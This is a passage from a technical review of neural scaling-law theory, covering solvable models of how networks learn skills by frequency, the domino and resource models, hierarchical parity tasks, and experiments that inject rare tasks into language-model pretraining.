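In terms of α, the floor falls as m^(−α), as in the quanta and multilinear models, but the time exponent is 2α/(α+1), twice the multilinear value. In the multilinear model, a skill's frequency sets both its share of the loss and its learning speed, so a skill with a hundredth of the loss share takes a hundred times as long to learn. In the teacher-student model, the loss share is a_p² but the speed is proportional to a_p, so such a skill takes only ten times as long. With α = 0.6, the hundredth direction takes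 about 40 times as long to learn as the first, compared with 1,600 times in the multilinear model.

### Why a tuned learning rate halves the exponent

This derivation treats training as a smooth flow, with time equal to the number of steps times the learning rate η. Real training uses one random example per step, and noise in the examples makes the overlap fluctuate randomly as well as grow.

For k = 4, the random part of the squared overlap after n steps is about η·√(n/d). It has to stay below the starting value of about 1/d, or it will swamp the signal. The search takes about n = d/(η·a) steps, ignoring constants. Together these conditions limit the learning rate to about a/d², and at that rate the search takes about d³/a² examples. A weaker direction needs more examples both because its pull is weaker and because it requires a smaller learning rate. Direction p therefore needs a number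 of examples proportional to 1/a_p², or p^(α+1), instead of p^((α+1)/2).

Ren and colleagues then fix the number of examples in advance and choose the largest learning rate that still works for the weakest direction the student can learn from that many examples. They call this an unstable discretisation, because the steps are too large for even weaker directions. Those directions never converge, but they do no harm before the run ends. The final loss falls with the exponent α/(α+1), as in the multilinear model.

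| Quantity | Fixed learning rate | Learning rate tuned to the number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to learn direction p | p^((α+1)/2) | p^(α+1) |
| Exponent for examples | 2α/(α+1) | α/(α+1) |
| Exponent for student width | α | α |
| Exponent for compute | 2α/(α+3) | α/(α+2) |
| Exponent for examples at α = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The compute exponents assume that compute is split optimally between width and training steps. Ren and colleagues give the exponent for a fixed rate, and the other follows from the same calculation.

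The same network and data thus give two different exponents. Loss falls more steeply within a single run than across the end points of many runs, each tuned to its own length. Wu warns that the fixed-rate exponent can be misleading, since no single learning rate remains stable for increasingly weak directions. A learning rate that decays during training might follow the tuned law throughout a single run, but the paper leaves that to future work.

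### The simulation

Ren and colleagues tested the fixed-rate law with d = 2,048, P = 1,024, β = 0.8 and the fourth Hermite polynomial, for students of several widths. They ran gradient descent with a fixed step size on the exact average loss, so there was no sampling noise. Each loss curve fell as a power law and then levelled off at a value that depended on the width.

For β = 0.8, the best loss for a given amount of compute should fall with a slope of −1/3 on logarithmic axes, though the paper prints this exponent without its minus sign. The measured slope was slightly steeper than −1/3, which the paper attributes to the finite number of directions. This is plausible, because the missing directions beyond the 1,024th would hold about 1% of the student's starting loss. That is enough to steepen the curve of loss against time by about a tenth once the loss has fallen to 10% of its starting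 value.

This result is encouraging for the theory because the simulation is far outside the range of the theorem. But the simulation has no sampling noise, so it cannot test the tuned exponent α/(α+1), which is the one that applies to data.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The proof of decoupling needs an information exponent above 2. At k = 2 the squared overlap grows exponentially, so a neuron that starts 1% ahead of another stays only about 1% ahead, and no single neuron learns the direction on its own. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) solves this case for σ(z) = z² − 1. It uses an exact equation for how the student's neurons move as a group and bounds the solution above and below by decoupled systems. The wait is much shorter, growing only as log d, but the exponents for time and width are the same. Exact decoupling of individual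 neurons is therefore sufficient but not necessary for these laws.

The tuned exponent does not depend on gradient descent either. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied the best error any method can achieve with noisy answers and a number of examples proportional to d. For a broad class of even functions σ, direction p becomes detectable after about p^(α+1)·d examples, and the best possible error falls with the exponent α/(α+1). A simple method that reads the directions off a matrix built from the data achieves the same rate. The underlying statistical rule is that detecting a signal of strength a in noise takes a number of examples proportional to 1/a². For some functions, including the fourth Hermite polynomial of the simulation, the best efficient method they analyse has only half that exponent. This does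 not contradict the student's α/(α+1), because the student uses on the order of d³ examples, far more than d.

A student that reuses a fixed, noisy dataset can also overfit. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the exponent α/(α+1) for quadratic networks with well-chosen weight decay. With too little weight decay, the network fits the noise, and its error peaks when the number of examples is around d².

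Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, let the number of teacher neurons grow in proportion to d, a case the sharp-transition theorem excludes. Their derivation is not rigorous, but it agreed with simulations at d = 200 and 100 teacher neurons. The best possible learner still acquires features in sudden jumps. Its error falls as a power law with exponent α/(α+1) until it has found every feature, then with exponent 1. They also trained students with Adam on 40,000 noisy examples. A student narrower than the teacher did better than one of full width, because the extra neurons fitted noise in directions that could not be learned from the data. In the noiseless law of Ren and colleagues, extra width never does harm.

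Depth can change the exponent. With two hidden layers, Nguyen and Barbier find that the best possible learner learns the whole first layer in one jump, together with the strongest features of the second. After that the error falls with exponent 1 regardless of the features' strengths, presumably because every later feature relies on the same first layer. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, studied a different layered target, in which the weights a_p of the first-layer features follow a power law. A method designed for this target recovers the features one by one, each after a number of examples proportional to 1/a_p², and the error again falls as a power law, with an exponent set by the weights. Whether the smooth curve reflects the strengths of individual skills thus depends on which part of the network has the power law.

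The Gaussian inputs also matter, because they vary equally in every direction and real data do not. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, analysed a single quadratic neuron whose input variance follows a power law across directions. The neuron leaves its starting plateau quickly but then converges slowly as it learns the directions in which the inputs hardly vary, so the learning curve of a single skill has a long tail.

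All the teacher's neurons also share one response function, so the skills differ in difficulty only because they differ in strength. If one skill had k = 6 and another of equal strength had k = 4, the search times above imply that the first would take roughly d times as long. Wu lists mixed information exponents among the open problems, along with the case k = 1, which includes the ReLU neurons that Michaud and colleagues and Nam and colleagues used in their parity experiments.

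## When skills depend on or compete with one another

In the models so far, learning one skill does not affect the others, either by construction or, in Ren and colleagues' teacher-student network, because the weights start out tiny. In an ordinary network, skills may compete for the same parameters, so that progress on one delays another, or one skill may depend on another, as long division depends on subtraction.

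### Skills as directions among shared parameters

Liu and colleagues represent competition with what they call the geometry model. The network's parameters are the coordinates of a point, and training moves the point away from its start. Each skill has its own random direction in this space, and the skill level s_k is the distance the point has moved along that direction. The network has mastered a skill when s_k = 1, so the loss is

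L = p_1·(1 − s_1)² + p_2·(1 − s_2)² + …

If there are at least as many parameters as skills, Liu and colleagues make all the directions perpendicular. Plain gradient descent then gives s_k = 1 − e^(−2η·p_k·t) for every skill, as in the linear model of Nam and colleagues.

Sign descent, by contrast, moves every parameter by the same small amount at each step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. (Adam becomes sign descent when its averaging is switched off.) Every skill contributes to the gradient of every parameter, and the largest contribution determines the sign. At first, that contribution nearly always comes from the most common skill. The resulting movement is unrelated to the second skill's direction, so the second skill stalls. When the first skill is almost learned, its contribution shrinks, and the second skill's contribution begins to determine the signs. Liu and colleagues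 call this the domino effect.

In a simulation of two skills sharing 1,000 parameters, the time to learn the second skill grew as 1/p_2 under gradient descent. Under sign descent, it levelled off at twice the time taken to learn the first, however rare the second skill was. Adam's times lay between those of the other two methods.

The effect requires shared parameters. Liu and colleagues also ran sign descent on a loss with four terms weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each term depended on a single parameter, all four fell at the same pace. When they rotated the coordinates so that every term depended on all four parameters, the terms fell one after another.

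Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in a network trained to square two numbers, x and y, where y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x². They then split the network into two halves with no connections between them, one for each number. In most runs the halves finished learning at about the same time, so most of the delay came from sharing parameters and not from the rarity of nonzero y itself.

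### The resource model: a fixed rate of progress

The geometry model has to track every parameter. The resource model keeps only the missing part of each skill, u_k = 1 − s_k, and divides the optimiser's effort among the skills according to how hard each one pushes:

du_k/dt = −η·p_k·u_k / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + N_0).

Here η is an effective learning rate, and N_0 stands for effort wasted on noise. Liu and colleagues fit N_0 to the geometry model. N_0 is larger when the learning rate is higher or the batches are smaller.

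The right-hand side is the same for every skill except for the factor p_k·u_k, so all the skills share one time variable z, and u_k = e^(−p_k·z). These are the same curves as under gradient descent, but z increases faster as the remaining push shrinks. When N_0 = 0, adding up the equations shows that the sum of all skill levels rises at the constant rate η, so a rare skill requires the same amount of training as a common one. The table compares the times two skills take to reach 95%.

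| Frequencies of the two skills | Time ratio under gradient descent | Time ratio in the resource model, no waste |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 95% and 5% | 19 | 1.8 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 2.0 |

Waste changes this in the long run. The training time is the sum of all skill levels plus N_0·z, divided by η. With power-law frequencies the sum grows only as z^(1/(α+1)), so the wasted part, N_0·z, eventually dominates. From then on z grows at a constant rate, and the learning time is proportional to 1/p_k again. For example, with α = 1 and N_0 equal to 1% of the initial push, the two parts are equal once the skill levels add up to about 190. The loss should therefore fall with exponent α early in training and α/(α+1) later. This may be one reason the 500-task parity networks trained with Adam had exponents between those two values.

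### The domino model and its exponents

Now suppose that no effort is wasted and each skill is far rarer than the one before. The first skill receives all the effort and rises in a straight line, finishing after a time t_0 = 1/η. The second then does the same, and skill k finishes at k·t_0. This is the domino model. As in the multilinear model, skills stay on a plateau before they rise, but here the plateau lasts until the earlier skills finish. In the multilinear model, small weights delay a skill even when it is learned alone.

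Because every skill takes the same time to learn, the step exponent is α instead of α/(α+1). Liu and colleagues write the frequencies as k^(−α), so their α is one larger than the α used here, and their exponent α − 1 is α in this notation.

| Model | Time to learn skill k | 100th skill compared with the first, α = 0.6 | Exponent for steps | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | k^(α+1) | 1,600 times as long | α/(α+1) = 0.375 | α = 0.6 |
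| Domino | k | 100 times as long | α = 0.6 | α = 0.6 |

The two exponents are equal in the domino model because each further skill takes the same number of steps and the same number of parameters. Strictly, power-law skill frequencies contradict the model's premise that skills are learned one at a time. At α = 0.6, the 100th skill is only 1.6% more common than the 101st, and in the simulations skills were learned cleanly in sequence only for steep frequencies and the first few skills. But the exponent doesn't require a strict sequence, since the resource model without waste gives the same one.

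Liu and colleagues suggest that equal exponents fit language models better. The original Chinchilla fit gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published plot and found that the optimiser used for the original fit had stopped too early. Their fit gave 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. Given that parameter exponent, the quanta relation would predict 0.26 for data.

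Both numbers are less certain than their standard errors imply. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative fits to four published sets of runs, including this reconstruction. They found fits at least as good as the standard procedure's, but the extrapolations differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If two exponents appear equal in one such fit, that is therefore weak evidence for the domino model. Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data than for parameters, which is inconsistent with both models.

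The effect of the optimiser has firmer support. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a model that predicts each word from the previous one. Each weight belongs to one pair of words, so the skills can't compete for parameters. For α > 0, gradient descent gives the quanta exponent, α/(α+1). For α = 0, which is Zipf's law for words, gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size. Sign descent needs a number that grows only as the square root, which is about a hundred times fewer steps for common vocabulary sizes. For α > 0, though, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent, so ignoring gradient size doesn't always help with rare skills.

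### More skills than parameters

If the skills outnumber the parameters, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a step that improves one skill can damage another. In geometry models with 10 parameters and up to 100 skills, some skills improved and then declined, and some ended up worse than at the start, two patterns that no model with separate skills produces.

This interference also changed the parameter exponent, which was consistently larger than α with 1,000 skills. For α = 0, where the quanta and domino models predict an exponent of zero, it was about 0.34, the Chinchilla value. The match is probably less meaningful than it looks, because the list of skills is finite. Even without interference, if a network learned the n most common of 1,000 skills with α = 0, its loss would fall with an average exponent of 0.37 between n = 10 and n = 250.

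Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give a cleaner case. Their network must compress thousands of features into a much narrower layer and then recover them. When training leads it to store only the most common features, the loss falls with width at a rate set by the feature frequencies, with exponent α. When training leads it to store all of them as overlapping directions, the error comes from the overlaps. The squared overlap between crowded directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies follow a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The frequency exponent matters again only for steep power laws.

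### Skills that build on other skills

To study dependence, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on three parities at once: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and all four bits together. The third task is the parity of the other two answers, and the network began to learn it just after mastering them. Competition could also produce this order, because a four-bit parity starts with a weaker gradient. To test this, they replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but shares no bits with the others. The network learned this replacement much later than it had learned the original, so it must have been reusing the two simpler parities to learn the original task.

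For a larger version with a composite of four parities, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) report in *On the creation of narrow AI* that 27 of 40 networks learned the composite when the training data included its parts, and none of 40 did when the data left them out.

The resource model can represent dependence by multiplying a skill's learning speed by a gate that opens once its prerequisites are in place. Liu and colleagues use the product of the prerequisites' skill levels, each raised to a power γ. They print γ = 0.01, but with that value a gate with two prerequisites would be 91% open when each was only 1% learned. A gate that opens near completion needs a large γ. In one simulation, three skills form a chain in which the rarest comes first and the most common last, and the network learns them in that order.

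### Demand and conditional complexity

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put frequency and dependence into one rule. The demand for a skill, p, is the share of examples that require it. Suppose that in the network's current state there is a direction in parameter space that builds the skill. Let d be how far the network has to move along it, and let s be the average push along it from an example that needs the skill. Examples that don't need the skill give no consistent push, so gradient descent covers a distance η·p·s per step, and the learning time is

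T = d/(η·p·s) ∝ κ/p, where κ = d/s.

Minniti and colleagues call κ the conditional complexity, because it depends on what the network has already learned. Of the skills it can currently learn, the network next learns the one with the highest ratio p/κ. If κ is the same for every skill, the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p and the network learns the most frequent skills first, as in the quanta model.

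Suppose that 10% of examples require a simple skill with κ = 1, and 30% require a composite skill with κ = 6 for a network learning from scratch and κ = 2 for one that has the simple skill. The ratios of frequency to κ are initially 0.10 and 0.05, so the network learns the simple skill first, which raises the composite skill's ratio to 0.15. If 70% of examples required the composite skill instead, its initial ratio would be about 0.12, and the network would learn it without learning the simple skill first.

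### Hierarchical sparse parity

To test the rule, Minniti and colleagues arranged parity tasks in trees. Each task has its own pair of bits. The answer to a task at the root of a tree is the parity of its pair. The answer to any other task is the NAND of its own pair's parity and its parent's answer, so it is 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. In the string 1011001011, suppose the root uses bits 2 and 3 and its child uses bits 7 and 8. Both parities are 1, so the root's answer is 1 and the child's is 0. The network receives the bits and a label for the task, but not the tree or the parent's answer.

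They began with 64 separate tasks, with no trees and with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but the drop in the weighted total was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task. Frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks in exact order of frequency. With new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies to tasks, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Although all the tasks were two-bit parities, and so nominally equal in difficulty, the network learned them only roughly in order of frequency.

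They then trained a network on 32 tasks, each with two parts: a single bit private to the task and a three-bit parity shared by eight tasks. The theory predicts a loss of 0.81 bits when the network has learned neither part, because the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time. Learning one part lowers the loss to half a bit, because the answer is certain when that part is 0 and depends on the other part when it is 1. In the task they followed, the network acquired the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit until the network learned the shared parity, which passed the test for acquisition at step 12,550.

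The shared parity is needed for more examples than any one private bit, yet the network took about 17 times as long to learn it. Under the rule, the parity's κ must therefore be at least 17 times as large as a private bit's. This was a single run, and a loss that falls in two steps does not prove that the network computes the two parts separately.

The clearest departure from a fixed order came from two-level trees. Minniti and colleagues varied only how often the child task appeared in the data compared with its parent, and counted which task the network learned first in 96 parent-child pairs over three runs.

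| Child's frequency compared with its parent's | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The child's answer depends on the parent's bits, so a network that has learned the child must be using those bits, but evidently in a form that doesn't help it answer questions about the parent. Learning the parent first therefore helps the network learn the child but isn't required, and the mix of training data determines whether the network does so.

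In a deeper forest of 60 tasks, learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.98, close to the 1/p rule, and each extra level added about 14% to the learning time. Michaud and colleagues had measured an exponent of −0.81 in their flat parity experiment, so even the dependence on frequency differs between set-ups.

### Costs that grow with rank

A tree structure could also explain why skill frequencies follow a power law. General skills near the root come up more often than the many specialised ones further down. If each task has two children, and demand for a task falls by a factor β with each level, the number of tasks up to depth d grows as 2^d while demand falls as β^(−d). Demand therefore falls with rank k as k^(−(1+α)), where 1 + α = log β/log 2. For example, β ≈ 2.38 gives α = 0.25.

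Specialised skills may also be more expensive. Suppose skill k takes up a number of parameters proportional to k^(δ_P). The first n skills then need n^(1+δ_P) parameters, so the loss n^(−α) falls as N^(−α/(1+δ_P)). Suppose also that learning skill k takes a number of relevant examples proportional to k^(δ_D). The last skill learned from D examples satisfies D·n^(−(1+α)) ∝ n^(δ_D), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α+δ_D)). For α = 0.4:

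| δ_P = δ_D | Cost of the 100th skill compared with the first | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

When both δ's are zero, these are the quanta exponents. The domino model corresponds to δ_D = −α, because there a rarer skill needs fewer examples of its own. If δ_P exceeds α + δ_D, the data exponent is the larger one, as in Kaplan and colleagues' measurements. Suitable δ's can fit any pair of exponents, so the relation between the two exponents does not test the theory unless someone independently measures how many parameters and examples each skill needs.

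Minniti and colleagues tested the formulas only with both δ's set to zero. To test the formula for parameters, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks. To test the formula for data, they tracked one wide network per value of α as it trained on fresh examples, then fitted the stretch between an early and a late plateau, both as a whole and in separate halves.

| α | Fitted parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent | Earlier half | Later half |
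|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents differ from α by 1.4% to 5.7%. But the range is narrow. At α = 0.20, half of all questions are about the deepest level of the trees, so the intended power law covers only about the first halving of the loss. The data exponents are off by 9.9% to 26.7%, and the slopes of the two halves of each curve differ by far more than that. Each curve was still bending, so the overall slope depends on where the fit starts and stops.

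### Which predictions survive without decoupling

The smooth fall in total loss is the most robust result. It holds whether the network learns its skills independently, one after another, or in a tree of prerequisites. It would fail if a single prerequisite unlocked a large share of the skills at once, like the first layer that Nguyen and Barbier's ideal learner acquires in one jump. Among skills of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones also still tend to be learned first.

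How long a skill takes to learn depends not only on its frequency but also on the optimiser, the sharing of parameters, the skill's difficulty and what the network already knows, so a single clock does not fit all skills. These factors can also change the loss exponent. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, networks learned sequences generated by layered rules, with Zipf frequencies in one layer. When they had to classify whole sequences, the error fell with the usual exponent α/(α+1), but only after a delay that each additional layer multiplied by the number of rules per symbol. When they had to predict the next token, as language models do, the hierarchy set the exponent, and the frequencies affected only the finer shape of the curve.

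## Rare tasks mixed into language-model training

The experiments so far trained networks on artificial data, where the experimenter sets how often each skill appears. These frequencies are hard to measure in ordinary text because the same task can be worded in many ways. Huang and colleagues therefore mixed artificial tasks into ordinary text at rates they chose and trained language models on the result.

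### The injected tasks

The models used the design of OLMo, a family of language models with openly published code and training data. They came in five sizes, with nominally 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and differed mainly in width. Training ran for about 50,000 steps on up to 210 billion tokens of text.

To make tasks that ordinary text would not teach, they picked 100 random tokens and gave each a secret value from 0 to 99. Each instance consists of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two other arbitrary tokens, which stand for "true" and "false". For example, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a smaller value than "analyze", because "pony" stands for "true". In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum reaches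 100. For example, tokens with values 62 and 75 are followed by the token with value 37.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Huang and colleagues used half of them for training and kept the other half for testing. A model that has only memorised the training pairs can only guess on the test pairs, so test accuracy shows whether it has learned the rule.

Each task instance replaced the first few tokens of a training sequence. The table shows the amount of exposure at several injection rates for the comparison task, which used batches of 4.2 million tokens.

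| Injection rate | Instances per token of text | Instances in 50,000 steps | Average appearances of each training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per batch | 2.4 × 10^(−4) | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 10 per batch | 2.4 × 10^(−6) | 500,000 | 100 |
| 1 per batch | 2.4 × 10^(−7) | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1 per 10 batches | 2.4 × 10^(−8) | 5,000 | 1 |

(The paper gives 7.8 × 10^(−3) as its highest rate. That equals four task tokens in every 512, so it probably counts tokens instead of instances.)

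### Which models learned which tasks

Larger models learned rarer tasks. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that almost all the successes were in the larger models, on tasks that appeared more often in training.

With 10 to 100 comparison instances per batch, model size mainly affected how fast the models learned. Models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task when they reached a given loss on ordinary text. With one instance per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another. Their loss on the task levelled off, each at a different value, while the larger models kept improving.

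Each model learned the comparison task sooner when the task was more frequent. Huang and colleagues also tracked two tasks that occur naturally in the text, adding two numbers below 100 and naming a larger number after "it has increased from 40 to". They searched the training data to estimate how often these occur. The models learned the injected and natural tasks in order of frequency, with the most frequent first. The quanta and multilinear models predict this order, and here it appeared in models trained mostly on ordinary text.

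Memorising and learning the rule were easier to tell apart in modular addition than in comparison. Only the larger models trained at the higher rates showed grokking, in which they memorised the training pairs first and solved the test pairs later. In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer's activity that stores the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along that direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as the rule requires in 96% of cases. Larger models, and models that saw the task more often, represented this order better, which agrees with their test scores.

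The number of examples a model has seen doesn't alone determine when it learns the task. At one instance per batch, larger models reached a lower loss on the comparison task than smaller ones given the same compute. With that compute, the 1-billion-parameter model processes about 3.4 times fewer tokens than the 300-million-parameter model, so it did better after seeing fewer instances. In the multilinear model's extension to real networks, the number of examples a skill needs and the number of neurons it needs are separate constants, but the OLMo results suggest that the number of examples needed depends on the size of the network.

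The small models' flat loss curves are weak evidence that they would never learn the task. The runs stopped after 50,000 steps, and a skill that will appear after a long plateau looks the same during the plateau as one that never will. Huang and colleagues tested longer training only in a simplified network.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

The simplified network learns 32 linear regression tasks. It compresses its input into N numbers, which all the tasks share, and computes each task's answer from them. Each task depends on several features of the input, some more important than others. The best network of width N keeps the N features, across all tasks, with the highest product of task frequency and importance within the task.

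In most runs, a task's frequency fell as the inverse square of its rank, and a feature's importance fell as the inverse square of its rank within its task. The usefulness of feature j of task k is then proportional to 1/(k·j)², so the network keeps the features with the smallest k·j. With eight neurons, it keeps four features of the most common task, two of the next, and one each of the third and fourth. It keeps none from the other 28 tasks, although eight neurons could hold the main feature of eight tasks. If every task has at least 31 features, 113 features rank ahead of the main feature of the rarest task.

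In the multilinear model, by contrast, a network finishes learning one skill before it assigns neurons to the next. The ranking also means a small network can fail at a task it has enough neurons to perform, because using them for that task would raise the total loss.

Trained networks kept the features that the rule predicts. When every task had only one feature, networks first learned task k at width k, to within the spacing of the widths tested. When Huang and colleagues made the rarer tasks more complex than the common ones, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, but the ranking by usefulness still predicted the losses. They also extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, but at least in the simplified network, this did not make up for a lack of width. Tasks beyond a network's capacity stayed at the level of an uninformed guess, with no sign of slow improvement.

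### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up. To explain how training gets there, Huang and colleagues consider one neuron and two tasks, each of which needs the neuron to point in a different direction. Suppose the neuron points in the common task's direction and a rare example turns it slightly away. Each common example then multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 36% of the angle is left after 50 common examples and 2% after 200. If 200 common examples separate two rare ones, the second therefore starts almost from scratch.

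With two neurons, one can settle on each task. More generally, the pull of the common tasks weakens once the network has learned them. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of this pull is at most

2·√(λ·δ),

where δ is the part of the common tasks that the network still lacks and λ is the strength of their strongest feature. Reducing δ a hundredfold lowers this limit tenfold. In the trained networks, the rare task stayed at chance level as long as δ was above a threshold calculated in advance, and improved steeply once δ fell below it.

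In the domino model, too, a rare skill is learned only after the common ones are nearly complete, but the network always finishes learning the common skills. A network too narrow to finish them keeps receiving strong updates from the common tasks, so it never learns the rare skill.

### The same frequency with longer gaps

If forgetting matters, the spacing of rare examples should matter as well as their number. Huang and colleagues tested this by injecting N instances of the comparison task every N batches, with N between 1 and 100, so the overall frequency was the same in every run. Loss on the task was almost identical across short gaps but higher with long ones. With N = 100, larger models forgot less between injections.

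The solvable models do not predict this. In them, a skill's progress depends only on its frequency multiplied by the training time, as though every step contained a small, constant amount of each skill. This is a good approximation if the parameters hardly move between two appearances of a skill, but a poor one if training on common tasks has time to undo what the model learned from the first appearance.

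With gaps of up to 1,280 steps between injections, narrow versions of the simplified network learned some of the rare task after each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide versions kept enough to build on. Forgetting may not account for the whole effect of the gap, though. Huang and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW (a variant of Adam), which rescaled the updates, and they also capped the size of each gradient. At the longest gap, an injection filled about 400 of the 512 places in a batch, and because of the cap, the network could learn less from such a burst than from the same examples spread over many steps. But the cap cannot explain the loss of signal between injections, which is directly visible.

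*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that timing matters. It compared ways of ordering the training text for models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. An ordering based on the variety of verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average. The gains were largest from 14 million to 70 million parameters and absent at 410 million. This is consistent with small models being more sensitive to when they see an example, though the study did not measure forgetting. Other orderings had no consistent effect, and one made some grammatical skills worse.

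### Interference in the gradients

Huang and colleagues also looked for interference in the OLMo models themselves. They computed the direction in which the comparison task's examples would push the first-layer neurons that mattered most for that task. They measured how closely each training batch's gradient matched that direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

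In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. These values are small because each batch holds millions of tokens of other text. The gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, that similarity was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and the similarity of the whole gradient varied widely from batch to batch.

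So ordinary text disturbs the task's neurons much more in the small model. The average similarity of 0.10 is positive, which on its own would help the task, so the damage would have to come from swings in the similarity. Some of the difference between the models also comes from their widths, because unrelated directions overlap more in a narrow network than in a wide one.

Huang and colleagues regard interference as one of several explanations, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example. The injected tasks use arbitrary tokens and rely on no other language skill, so their frequency is easy to control, but they lack the prerequisites that many real skills have. Huang and colleagues did not test models with more than 4 billion parameters or models trained far beyond the usual length.

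### Wrong answers before the right one

In the solvable models, a network guesses until it learns a skill, but language models often use other strategies first. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models of 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences comparing the areas of two countries. The models went through up to three phases. They first chose the country they had seen mentioned more often, then chose by position in the sentence, and finally by area.

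The last phase depended on how much of the 1.1 billion tokens of training data came from the task:

| Share of task data | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | The model never learned to compare areas and kept choosing by position |
| 0.1% | Correct comparison began around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Correct comparison began within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

Chan and colleagues conclude that below a critical density, learning the task reduces the loss too little to displace the shortcuts. Their runs don't fully rule out slow learning as the explanation. If learning time is proportional to 1/p, a task that emerges at step 2,500 with 0.1% of the data would emerge around step 25,000 with 0.01%. Each model made only two passes over the data, so training may have ended too soon. The shortcuts are clearer evidence against the solvable models' picture of a plateau during which the model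 learns nothing about the task. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often the countries appeared, the early preference for frequently mentioned countries weakened and the correct rule emerged sooner.

A half-developed ability can push accuracy below chance. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model preferred the correct name over the repeated one in only 32% of cases. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, and the model later reached near-perfect accuracy. The dip also appeared in all nine other training runs they examined.

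Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the cause to attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads had already learned to copy the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it was still almost inactive. When they replaced the copying heads' output with its average over sentences without a repeated name, the preference shifted towards the right answer. In this case, learning one component temporarily harms a task that needs two. A model with decoupled skills cannot reproduce this effect.

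### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 tasks through the training of ten language models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital city, and 38 were composites, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. The researchers recorded the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) at which accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold.

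With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models first learned copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to, then changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step and composite tasks. The correlation was 0.87 for two models with very different training data, one mostly natural language and the other rich in code.

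The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. When Liu, Sun and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a set fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. They argue that the relative measure is misleading because a model that never gets beyond 10% on a task would count as having learned it at 5%. But the fixed threshold may inflate the correlation. It ties all the tasks a model never learns for last place, so two models' rankings automatically match on the hard tasks that both fail.

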